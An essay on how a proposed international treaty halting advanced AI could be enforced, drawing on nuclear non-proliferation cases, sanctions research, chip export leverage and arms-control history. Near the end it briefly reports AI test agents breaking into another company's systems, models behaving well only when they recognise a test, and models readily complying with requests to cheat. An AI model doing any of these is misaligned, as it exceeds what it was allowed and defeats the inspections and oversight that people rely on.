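A great power can put pressure on a small country that it would not risk putting on an equal. It can refuse to sell technology, close its markets, freeze bank accounts, or sabotage or bomb laboratories. The MIRI draft relies on this difference. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if those offers did not persuade them. Scher and colleagues think it could also suppress any AI development that continued outside the agreement.

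Each of these tools has its own requirements. Cutting off supplies fails if the target can make the goods itself or buy them elsewhere. Offering technology or market access works only if the target wants it and expects to keep it. A review, *International Economic Sanctions* (2025), finds that the success of sanctions depends on whether the senders credibly promise to lift them once the target complies, can bear their own costs, and can close off other markets and technologies. Sabotage requires secret access, and the target can often repair the damage. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Before using force, a government has to know where to strike and be fairly sure that the target cannot hit back hard.

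All of this is much easier when the great powers agree. If one of them doesn't, it can keep trading with the target, veto United Nations measures or supply air defences.

### Four nuclear cases

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes five countries as nuclear powers, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the four best-known cases, the treaty itself has a poor record, but the pressure that strong states applied around it has a better one. Critics of AI treaties often cite North Korea, which joined the NPT and built a bomb anyway, and conclude that such a treaty restrains only states that were never very determined.

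Iraq belonged to the treaty from the start but ran a secret weapons programme, which the treaty's ordinary inspections missed even though part of it was at a site that inspectors visited regularly. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies imposed sweeping sanctions. Economists tended to expect that the cost would make Saddam Hussein withdraw within a year, while many political scientists doubted it (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Economic Sanctions*). The allies went to war before either view could be tested.

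After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in Iraq and destroy the weapons they found. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed. This worked. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and never restarted it. But Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years, and in 1997 the American secretary of state rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed. Saddam Hussein therefore had little to gain by proving that the weapons were gone, and the United States went to war partly over a programme that no longer existed.

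Libya also joined the treaty and cheated. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and inspectors did not notice. It gave up the programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions, months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, the invasion of Iraq, and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Scholars still disagree about which of these mattered most. Libya had also made little progress, so it had less to give up than Iran would today. The treaty did not prevent the breach, but outside pressure and the offer of normal relations reversed it. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government cited Libya as a warning against disarming.

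North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The treaty delayed the bomb by less than 21 years, because the country started running its plutonium-producing reactor only around 1986 and would have needed years in any case. It put off inspections until 1992. When inspectors found discrepancies in the plutonium it had declared, it announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing the reactor, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. In 1994 the two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed.

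So a bargain outside the treaty produced a delay of perhaps eight years, on the best estimate. Pressure could not do more, partly because China feared a collapse on its border and kept supplying food and fuel. For AI, eight years would be a very long time. The freeze was also easy to check, since it covered a known site where inspectors were always present.

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and, as far as anyone knows, has not built a bomb. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions on its nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, and the 2015 deal followed. The United States left that deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent under the deal and the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take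 ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the first strikes, but Iran then shut them out. They had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), but a year later they had access only to the Bushehr power plant. They could not locate the 440 kilograms or a further 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد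 سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Force has probably reduced Iran's ability to make new material, but the outside world has lost track of the material Iran already had.

Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover, and military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, replies that no circumstances can suspend the duty to admit inspectors. In October Iran's foreign ministry said that the country would meet its obligations for as long as it stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that it was considering a Russian offer to take its uranium enriched to 60 percent, as Zee News' *Is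 Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported. In November members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In early December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed until its seven conditions were met, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

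Inspections, sanctions and bargaining delayed Iran for more than two decades. It is too early to tell whether the strikes have extended the delay or convinced Iran's leaders that they need a bomb. The great powers also no longer agree about Iran. In October 2026 Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda for a Security Council meeting on the subject, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

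An AI coalition that bombed a data centre could lose track of the surviving chips in the same way. Chips would be easier to hide than uranium, since they emit no radiation and can run in any building with enough power and cooling. Mishandling a case could also affect whether other countries comply. Kaplow (2014) tested this on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime and found strong evidence that an institution's past record influences whether states comply later.

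### How often sanctions succeed

Governments had about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, three times as many as a decade earlier. Felbermayr and colleagues count 1,547 cases since 1950, and in most years the United States accounts for almost half of those in force. Complete trade bans of the kind used on Iraq have nearly disappeared. They affected 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but have affected under a tenth of a percent since 2003. Most sanctions now restrict finance or travel and do not target trade.

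Estimates of how often sanctions succeed vary with the definition of success. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) gives about 30 percent, based on a 2020 study that used the Global Sanctions Database. The New York Times (2022) reported from the same database that sanctions fully achieved about 35 percent of their stated goals and at least partly achieved about half. E-International Relations cites an older dataset that gives about a third for American sanctions on the most optimistic measure. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, counts any meaningful change in behaviour as success and gives about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones. *The global sanctions data base*, by Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, reports that the success rate rose until 1995 and has fallen since. All these figures involve judgement, and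 some of the governments counted as successes might have changed course anyway.

They also leave out countries that gave in before anyone imposed sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission hides most of the effect of sanctions. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions against nuclear programmes credible. Since then, states that depend on the United States for trade or protection have mostly decided not to start such programmes. The states that did start them were isolated and had little to lose, so US sanctions against them failed.

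Suppose ten governments are considering building a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other two go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of zero, although the threat of sanctions had deterred eight of the ten governments.

Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after. The threat of sanctions probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because many more countries also joined the NPT in those decades and the Cold War ended. South Korea and Taiwan had already started their programmes when American pressure made them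 stop, which suggests that dependence matters more than whether the threat comes before or after a programme begins.

Dependence matters in the simple model of cheating too. With a prize of 100 for cheating and a loss of 20 if stopped, deterring a state took an 83 percent chance of stopping it, and an isolated state would be in about that position. A dependent state might lose 200 if stopped and get 30 from complying, so a 23 percent chance would be enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a coalition might deter most countries with ordinary inspections and still fail against one or two.

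Miller's finding also qualifies the point about great-power agreement. The United States could restrain its own dependants without help from Moscow or Beijing, but it needed their help with countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had other backers. For AI, an American law that automatically cut off chips to any state starting a prohibited project might deter many governments even before China agreed to anything. The states it didn't deter would mostly have few chips and researchers, which is somewhat reassuring. But if superintelligence looks more valuable than nuclear weapons, more governments may be willing to risk losing access to chips.

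### Chips as leverage

Almost every country depends on a few suppliers for advanced AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using Dutch machines from ASML. South Korean and American companies make the memory. The United States has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. It also leads Pax Silica, an initiative on technology and supply chains that includes India, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

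This gives some fairly small countries a great deal of influence, so calling them "weaker states" is misleading. The Netherlands would be harder to bully into an agreement than its size suggests, because the agreement would hardly work without Dutch export controls. Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with this kind of leverage to the governing council.

Smuggling weakens chip controls. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, which most governments could afford. Smugglers may have taken 10 to 100 times that many chips into China. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a government could do the same work two years later with about 1,100 chips, costing about $35 million at the same price. Suppliers can therefore stop a small country from building a giant data centre in the open, but they can't be sure of stopping it from collecting a few thousand chips through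 front companies.

Remote access is another gap, because a company that cannot buy chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country, and may hide behind an intermediary. But if an agreement put inspectors in every large data centre, renting would make enforcement easier, since the owner can cut off a customer within minutes, while nobody can take back a chip that has been sold. A coalition that wanted lasting influence over weaker states would therefore do better to rent them computing power than to sell them hardware. Those states would see this too, and many would want to own at least some of the chips they relied on.

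Chinese factories still make far fewer AI chips than Taiwan does, and less efficient ones, because they cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. As they catch up, the United States will lose the ability to cut off other countries by itself, since a government that Washington refuses could buy from Huawei. If China joined the agreement, the coalition would control its chip supply too. The United States and China would each still be tempted to sell to an excluded country while the other held back, so they would have to inspect each other's exports as well as data centres. American leverage over third countries is probably near its peak now, which is a reason to negotiate their participation early.

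### Making outsiders pay

A club of countries could put mild pressure on every state that stays outside, whereas an embargo punishes a few suspects. The economist William Nordhaus proposed such a club in *Climate Clubs* (2015) for climate change, where each country would like the others to cut emissions while it carries on as before. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join and is unrelated to how much carbon the goods contain.

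Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, all the other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The table gives its net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | If the US joins | If the US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

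Without a tariff, the United States would pay $11.9 billion to cut emissions if it joined, and would avoid $10.7 billion in climate damage, most of which it would avoid even if it stayed out. With the tariff, an outsider loses $15.6 billion in trade, while a member gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside.

Nordhaus then tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, all or most regions joined even with a very low tariff, and at $50, a 5 percent tariff almost achieved the target. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring everyone in. With middling tariffs, the world's actual average carbon price was lower under a $100 target than under a $50 one, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and a small club could not penalise outsiders much. An AI club that demanded too much could also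 end up with too few members to put pressure on outsiders.

A version for AI could exclude outsiders from chips, rented computing power and the best permitted models, or use tariffs as Nordhaus does. The choice affects who bears the cost. A small tariff tends to benefit the country that imposes it. In the model, an extra 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 percent and lowers China's by 0.018 percent. Under a chip embargo, the seller loses sales, so chip companies would lobby against it and members would be tempted to cheat. To address this, a club could compensate the companies or rely mainly on tariffs. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members, is a partial precedent.

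Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes amending trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. A small country might well have to accept the tariffs, but China would not, and it could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that many industries need. An AI club would therefore have to include both the United States and China, or the one left out would have a rival club. The club would also need a clear test of membership. Anyone can look up a country's carbon tax, but only inspectors can confirm that a country has no hidden cluster, so members would have to admit inspectors before they got the benefits. A tariff of a few percent might persuade a government to register its chips, but would be unlikely to persuade it to give up a project that it expected to bring lasting dominance.

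Countries without frontier AI companies could form a club too. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union should make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests before release and independent audits. The threat of losing access would fall on companies, which could comply without waiting for the US or Chinese government. The threat would be weaker against a company that kept its most capable models for its own research instead of selling them.

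### What weaker states could ask for

Weaker states have good reasons to distrust such arrangements. Under the NPT, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, a parliamentary spokesman, as saying that the treaty had "brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from attacks by nuclear powers. Iran's own secrecy contributed greatly to its troubles, but other governments will notice that a treaty member under inspection was bombed.

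An AI halt could be unequal even if every country had to obey the same limits. The United States and China would start with most of the chips, the best existing models and the only two seats on the council. A country with few data centres would give up the chance to catch up. India has argued that AI governance must not become a way of freezing the gap in capabilities, according to The Tribune. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for the UN to consider an AI body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China and India did not sign.

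Weaker states may give up less than it seems by joining an agreement. Few of them could have built a frontier model anyway, and they would suffer from an AI catastrophe as much as anyone. The people of a poor country may also gain more from cheap access to existing AI than from a national attempt to surpass it. But those gains depend on foreign suppliers, and a government that has watched the United States restrict chip exports will want more than a promise of continued access.

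A weaker state could ask for a guaranteed share of computing power and for permitted models it can run on its own soil. It could also ask for council seats, or at least a vote on the limits and on when they should end. Poorer countries could ask to pay less. Nordhaus would excuse the poorest from the club's obligations until they reached middle income. For AI that would be a mistake, because companies could move banned work to an exempt country. It would be safer to apply the limits everywhere and have richer members pay for inspectors and for public uses of AI in schools and hospitals. Such benefits would also help enforce the agreement, since a state that broke the rules could lose them.

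Protection from attack would be the hardest demand to meet. An air force could use a register of data centres, meant to guide inspectors, to choose its targets. Under the MIRI draft, weak states would be asked to give this register to the two countries most able to attack the sites. The weak states could reasonably demand that an independent body hold the details, and that the great powers promise not to attack any site that inspectors can enter freely. An honest coalition would give up little by making this promise, and a government that feared an attack would have a reason to let the inspectors in.

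## What can hold the strongest states to their word?

A coalition led by the United States and China could put heavy pressure on a small country. If the United States or China itself broke the agreement, the other members would have much less to threaten it with. Both are permanent members of the UN Security Council, so either can veto sanctions against itself. Both have nuclear weapons, so an air raid on their data centres could start a nuclear war. Their economies are big enough to hurt any country that cuts off trade with them. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths to the United States and other countries. The two governments agreed a truce, which they extended by two months in September 2026. CBS News reported that Washington was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to appropriate levels at that point.

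### The promise to Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the weapons, and in return Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed in the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994) that they would respect its borders and would not threaten or use force against it. They also promised to refrain from economic coercion (Encyclopedia of Ukraine, *Budapest Memorandum*). Ukraine had wanted the kind of guarantees allies give one another, but none of the three agreed (Euromaidan Press, 2014). They offered instead to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

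The United States and Russia reaffirmed these assurances in 2009, according to Polskie Radio (2025). Russia seized Crimea five years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It vetoed the Security Council's response both times. Western governments imposed sanctions, froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and armed Ukraine. They did not send troops to fight, largely because they feared a nuclear war. Russia has suffered heavy losses, but mainly because Ukraine fought back and other governments felt threatened. They would probably have reacted much the same way without the memorandum.

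The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* attributes the memorandum's failure to its drafting. The text had no mechanism to activate the assurances, nobody ratified it, and the signatories did not regard it as binding. Better drafting alone would hardly have saved Ukraine, though. Russia signed a friendship treaty recognising Ukraine's borders in 1997 and later ratified it, but broke that treaty too, along with the UN Charter. A binding duty to defend Ukraine might have deterred Russia, but no government was willing to take it on.

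The Shenzhen understanding about military AI is vaguer still. China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A government accused of violating such a general aim could easily say that it had promised nothing more specific.

### How three arms treaties ended

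The United States and Russia have more experience than anyone of limiting weapons between equals. Three of their main treaties have ended since 2002.

| Treaty | What the parties promised | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Almost no defences against long-range missiles | The United States gave notice in 2001 and left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Washington accused Russia of cheating in 2014 and left in 2019 |
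| New START, 2010 | At most 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

Leaving the missile-defence treaty had few consequences for the United States at first. Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never taken effect. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past American defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. If the withdrawal did lead to those weapons, the United States faced the consequences 16 years later, long after the president who made the decision had left office.

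Russia also violated the INF Treaty with little penalty. It denied having tested a banned cruise missile, and the United States responded for more than four years with talks and with export restrictions on two Russian companies. By the time the United States withdrew, Russia had deployed the missile. The United States tested a previously banned missile 16 days after the treaty ended. It had another reason to want to be free of the ban, since China had never joined the treaty and had built many such missiles.

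New START had a thorough inspection system, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The United States responded by withholding its own data. Both sides said they still kept to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although Trump later called the treaty "grossly violated".

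Putin then offered to observe the limits for another year. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, Trump never formally replied and wanted a better deal that included China. China refused because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the US have around 4,000 each. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, the two governments had no dialogue, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Experts cited by Reuters think each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years.

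In all three cases, the main penalty for breaking or leaving the treaty was losing the other side's restraint. This deters a government only while it values that restraint more than its own freedom. China's growing arsenal made Russian restraint less valuable to the United States, and an outsider that was catching up in AI could likewise make Chinese and American restraint less valuable to each other. The penalties were also slow, which was tolerable with missiles because they take years to build and deploy, but a training run may take days.

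One breach ended better, after the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled its illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the new treaty, and better relations with the West, more than he wanted the radar. A great power can be made to correct a breach if it wants something that the other side can withhold. This suggests holding back some benefits when an agreement is signed.

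### The inspection veto in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft's consensus rule would let either great power block an inspection of itself. Suppose China suspects a hidden cluster in Nevada and requests a challenge inspection. The American member of the Executive Council could block it by voting no. Even if that member voted yes, the United States would still have to approve the individual inspectors. Each council member can also veto decisions by the technical body. Adding members to the council would not solve the problem, because each new member would also get a veto.

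Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries watching each other directly. Each would use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered, and the parties would promise not to hide sites from one another's satellites.

Independent verification makes up for the veto quite well at large, declared data centres. Monitored training runs there need approval from both countries' inspectors, so a deadlock stops the training instead of the inspection. Verification fails at small, undeclared sites, which are the main reason for having challenge inspections. Neither country has inspectors there whose approval is needed, and satellites miss most small clusters. A refusal to admit inspectors would raise suspicion, but an honest government might also refuse in order to protect a military secret.

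Earlier treaties made inspections harder to block. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. No state has ever requested one, so nobody knows whether the rule would hold in a serious dispute. New START let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. The United States and China could grant each other these 20 as a right, and the limit would still prevent endless searches for military secrets. Either could still turn inspectors away, but only by openly breaching the treaty, whereas the present draft lets it block them lawfully by a vote.

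### Reciprocity and mutual vulnerability

Two equally powerful states can make an agreement safer by carrying it out in small steps. Suppose breaking the whole agreement at once would gain a state 100, while a working agreement is worth 30 to it. If the parties divide the work into ten equal steps and check each one before taking the next, a state that cheats at any step gains only about 10 and gives up the 30. Each side could, for example, open a few data centres at a time to inspection. But the steps may not be equal. If one hidden training run could gain the full 100, a state could comply with nine steps and get all of it by cheating on the other.

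Each side can also threaten to withhold something the other needs. American companies control much of the technology for advanced chips, and China controls most of the world's rare-earth processing. The rare-earth dispute suggests that such threats can work quickly, since they helped bring both sides to a truce. But carrying out a threat also hurts the country that made it, and the threats lose force as each government reduces its dependence on the other's supplies, which both are trying to do.

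An agreement also depends on the wider relationship between its parties. Some American analysts who distrust China argue that the two countries can make narrow deals on AI safety while remaining adversaries, as Washington and Moscow made narrow deals during the Cold War. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* doubts that such narrow cooperation will be enough as AI advances. New START supports this doubt, because Russia refused inspections over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the treaty. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly disrupt an AI agreement.

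### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers can already stop one another from seeking dominance through AI, because rivals could sabotage any such project. They could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear strategy's "mutual assured destruction". A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing, so it should prefer an agreement. The paper recommends building data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear to everyone in advance.

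Sabotage has the advantage of requiring neither a court nor a council vote. In the simple model of cheating, it raises the chance that a cheater is stopped, which matters most when the prize is large. It also works without a treaty, although inspections would help a government avoid attacking a harmless project by mistake.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, and a country that has suffered a nuclear attack knows it. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, while the saboteur is still guessing how far the rival has got. A training run that takes a few days is too fast to stop for anyone who doesn't already have access to the computers, while one that lasts months gives a saboteur a much better chance. If progress comes from thousands of small experiments, run by AI systems in several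 places, there is no single target to sabotage.

The last steps on the ladder are also hard to believe in. Few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centre over a danger that their own experts disagreed about. Covert sabotage is more credible, but it may only delay the project, as Stuxnet delayed Iran's. It also invites sabotage in return, and a government with better cyber weapons could use the same methods to get ahead in the race rather than stop it. Yudkowsky insists on announcing clear threats, but Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, disagrees. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira that "certain things don't have to be said".

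A threat of sabotage makes accidents more dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have taken the break-in for a deliberate attack. The new US-China communication channel could help. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House's summary of the September summit, the two countries will use it for "super intelligence" incidents, the administration's term for AI incidents. But The Tribune points out that they have not settled what counts as an incident or what each must tell the other. The nuclear hotline of 1963 was easier to use because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

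### Switches, licences and obedient agents

Engineers might be able to build some of the missing enforcement into the hardware. In one design, each country would install a sealed switch in the other's large data centres that would let it cut the power remotely. But the host country controls the building and could bypass the switch with a spare cable and a generator. The switch would work better as an alarm, since it could report tampering before a banned training run had got far.

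Licensed chips would be harder to bypass. Such a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, and each licence would need signatures from both governments. If either refused to sign, the chip would run only until the old licence expired. The length of the licence therefore determines how much a cheat can still do:

| Licence period | FLOP that 10,000 H100s can perform before they stop |
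|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 days | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 day | 4 × 10²³ |

Only the daily licence would stop the chips before they reached the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would also let a rival shut down a country's AI overnight. In a crisis over Taiwan, the United States or China could switch off systems that the other's hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on. The United States would have more to lose, because it has far more AI chips. Exempting military chips would ease the armed forces' concerns but create an obvious loophole.

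Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. The regulators would be unlikely to welcome an American-designed shut-off mechanism, and tens of millions of chips already in use have no such mechanism.

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build treaty commitments into the software of their AI agents. An agent would obey instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, it would look for treaty provisions that might apply, work out their plausible interpretations and estimate the chance that the action would be a breach. If that chance was above an agreed level, the agent would refuse.

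Ordinary AI agents could make cheating easier than it is now. A secret project run by people needs staff willing to break the law and keep quiet about it. An AI agent loyal only to its government has no conscience or career to hold it back, and it is less likely to talk to the press. In experiments, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. If AI systems come to do most AI research, agents that refuse to do forbidden research could therefore prevent cheating that limits on chips do not.

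The technical obstacles are serious. AI models can reason about international law quite well. In 2025, some AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading student competition got near-perfect scores. But models' explanations may not match how they reached their answers. In one set of tests, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law but then used other methods, such as relying on reports by non-profit groups. A model may also favour interpretations that suit its own government. Some models behave well only when they recognise a test, so passing a rival state's inspection would not prove much.

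Even perfect agents would bind only the states that used them. A government could show inspectors a compliant model and run a different one in another ministry, or remove the model's restrictions after the inspection. It could also divide a forbidden project into tasks that each looked harmless. To rule out such evasion, inspectors would have to check which models run on which chips, which is the verification problem the agents were supposed to ease. The agents would be most useful to a government that wanted to keep its word but feared that its own officials or machines would violate the agreement.

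### Obstacles in Washington

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the US Senate. New START passed with 71 votes to 26, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Harris considers an AI treaty a "non-starter" for this reason, and expects Trump and Xi to make a direct deal only after a disaster, such as a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million.

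A president can make such a deal without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily, as happened with the Iran nuclear agreement. Ratification gives only limited protection. George W. Bush withdrew from the missile-defence treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1972, without asking Congress. American law makes treaties harder to enter than to leave, so China has good reason to doubt that an American commitment would survive the next election.

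Congress could reduce this problem by writing the limits into ordinary law, which only another law could repeal. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate. It could pass a similar rule for an AI agreement, though a president might challenge it in court.

Many people in Washington currently oppose any binding deal. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports continuous talks and voluntary norms but advises negotiators to avoid binding commitments "at all costs". After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. As long as a president believes the lead is safe, Washington will see little value in Chinese restraint, so reciprocity will give the United States little reason to limit itself.

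### Obstacles in Beijing

Some American critics think that China would sign in order to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that American companies would mostly obey the limits because courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a closed state can cheat on a large scale. But the institute assumes that China intends to cheat, and its argument would apply to any treaty with a dictatorship, including several that the Soviet Union largely kept.

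A more careful version of the argument is that Beijing might mean to keep an agreement but fail to enforce it. Chinese regulators are not independent of the party, and local officials earn promotion through growth and investment. In the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors. Officials proud of their province's leading AI company could obstruct an inspection in similar ways. Fierce competition would also give companies their own reasons to split up a large training run or buy smuggled chips.

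China has overcome weak local enforcement when its leaders cared enough. Pollution figures improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials, and the country's civil nuclear industry works with international inspectors. An AI agreement could copy this by putting a central agency in charge and giving foreign inspectors direct access to data centres. The party's committees inside technology companies could help enforce the limits, or help hide a breach if the leadership ordered one. Weak local enforcement therefore seems manageable with good inspections, but a decision by national leaders to cheat, whether in Beijing or Washington, would be much harder to deal with.

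Both governments also lack the institutions they would need. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that at least eight Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none is clearly in charge of assessing the risks of frontier models. American testing of models is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. The roadmap therefore predicts one or two years of work on a set of overlapping arrangements rather than a single treaty.

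### What middle powers can do

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could stop delivering chip-making equipment and memory to the United States or China if either broke the agreement, but the threat is much more credible against China. South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and the United States has already persuaded the Dutch to restrict sales to China. A supply ban would also take effect too slowly to stop a breach that took only weeks.

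Their markets give them steadier influence. Washington and Beijing both want other countries to adopt their AI, and The Tribune argues that this rivalry gives India and others leverage. Large buyers could accept only AI agents that meet agreed standards, which might include obeying a treaty. The Tribune also urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two leaders settle these terms between themselves. But Japan, South Korea, Britain and India did not join the September call for a UN body on AI, so the countries with the most to offer are not yet acting together.

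Middle powers may be more useful as referees than as enforcers. In 1986 six of them, including Sweden, India and Mexico, offered to help monitor a halt to nuclear testing. The United States did not want a halt, and the offer came to nothing. If the United States and China both wanted an AI agreement, other countries could supply inspectors whom neither side controlled and hold some of the keys used to sign the licences that chips need to run. Suppose the United States, China and three other countries each held a key, and every licence needed three signatures. China could not switch off American chips by itself in a trade dispute, because the United States could still renew its licences with two of the other three. But if the United States broke the agreement and those three countries agreed that it had, they could refuse to sign, and its licensed chips would stop working when their current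 licences expired.

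## Why might a flawed treaty be worse than none?

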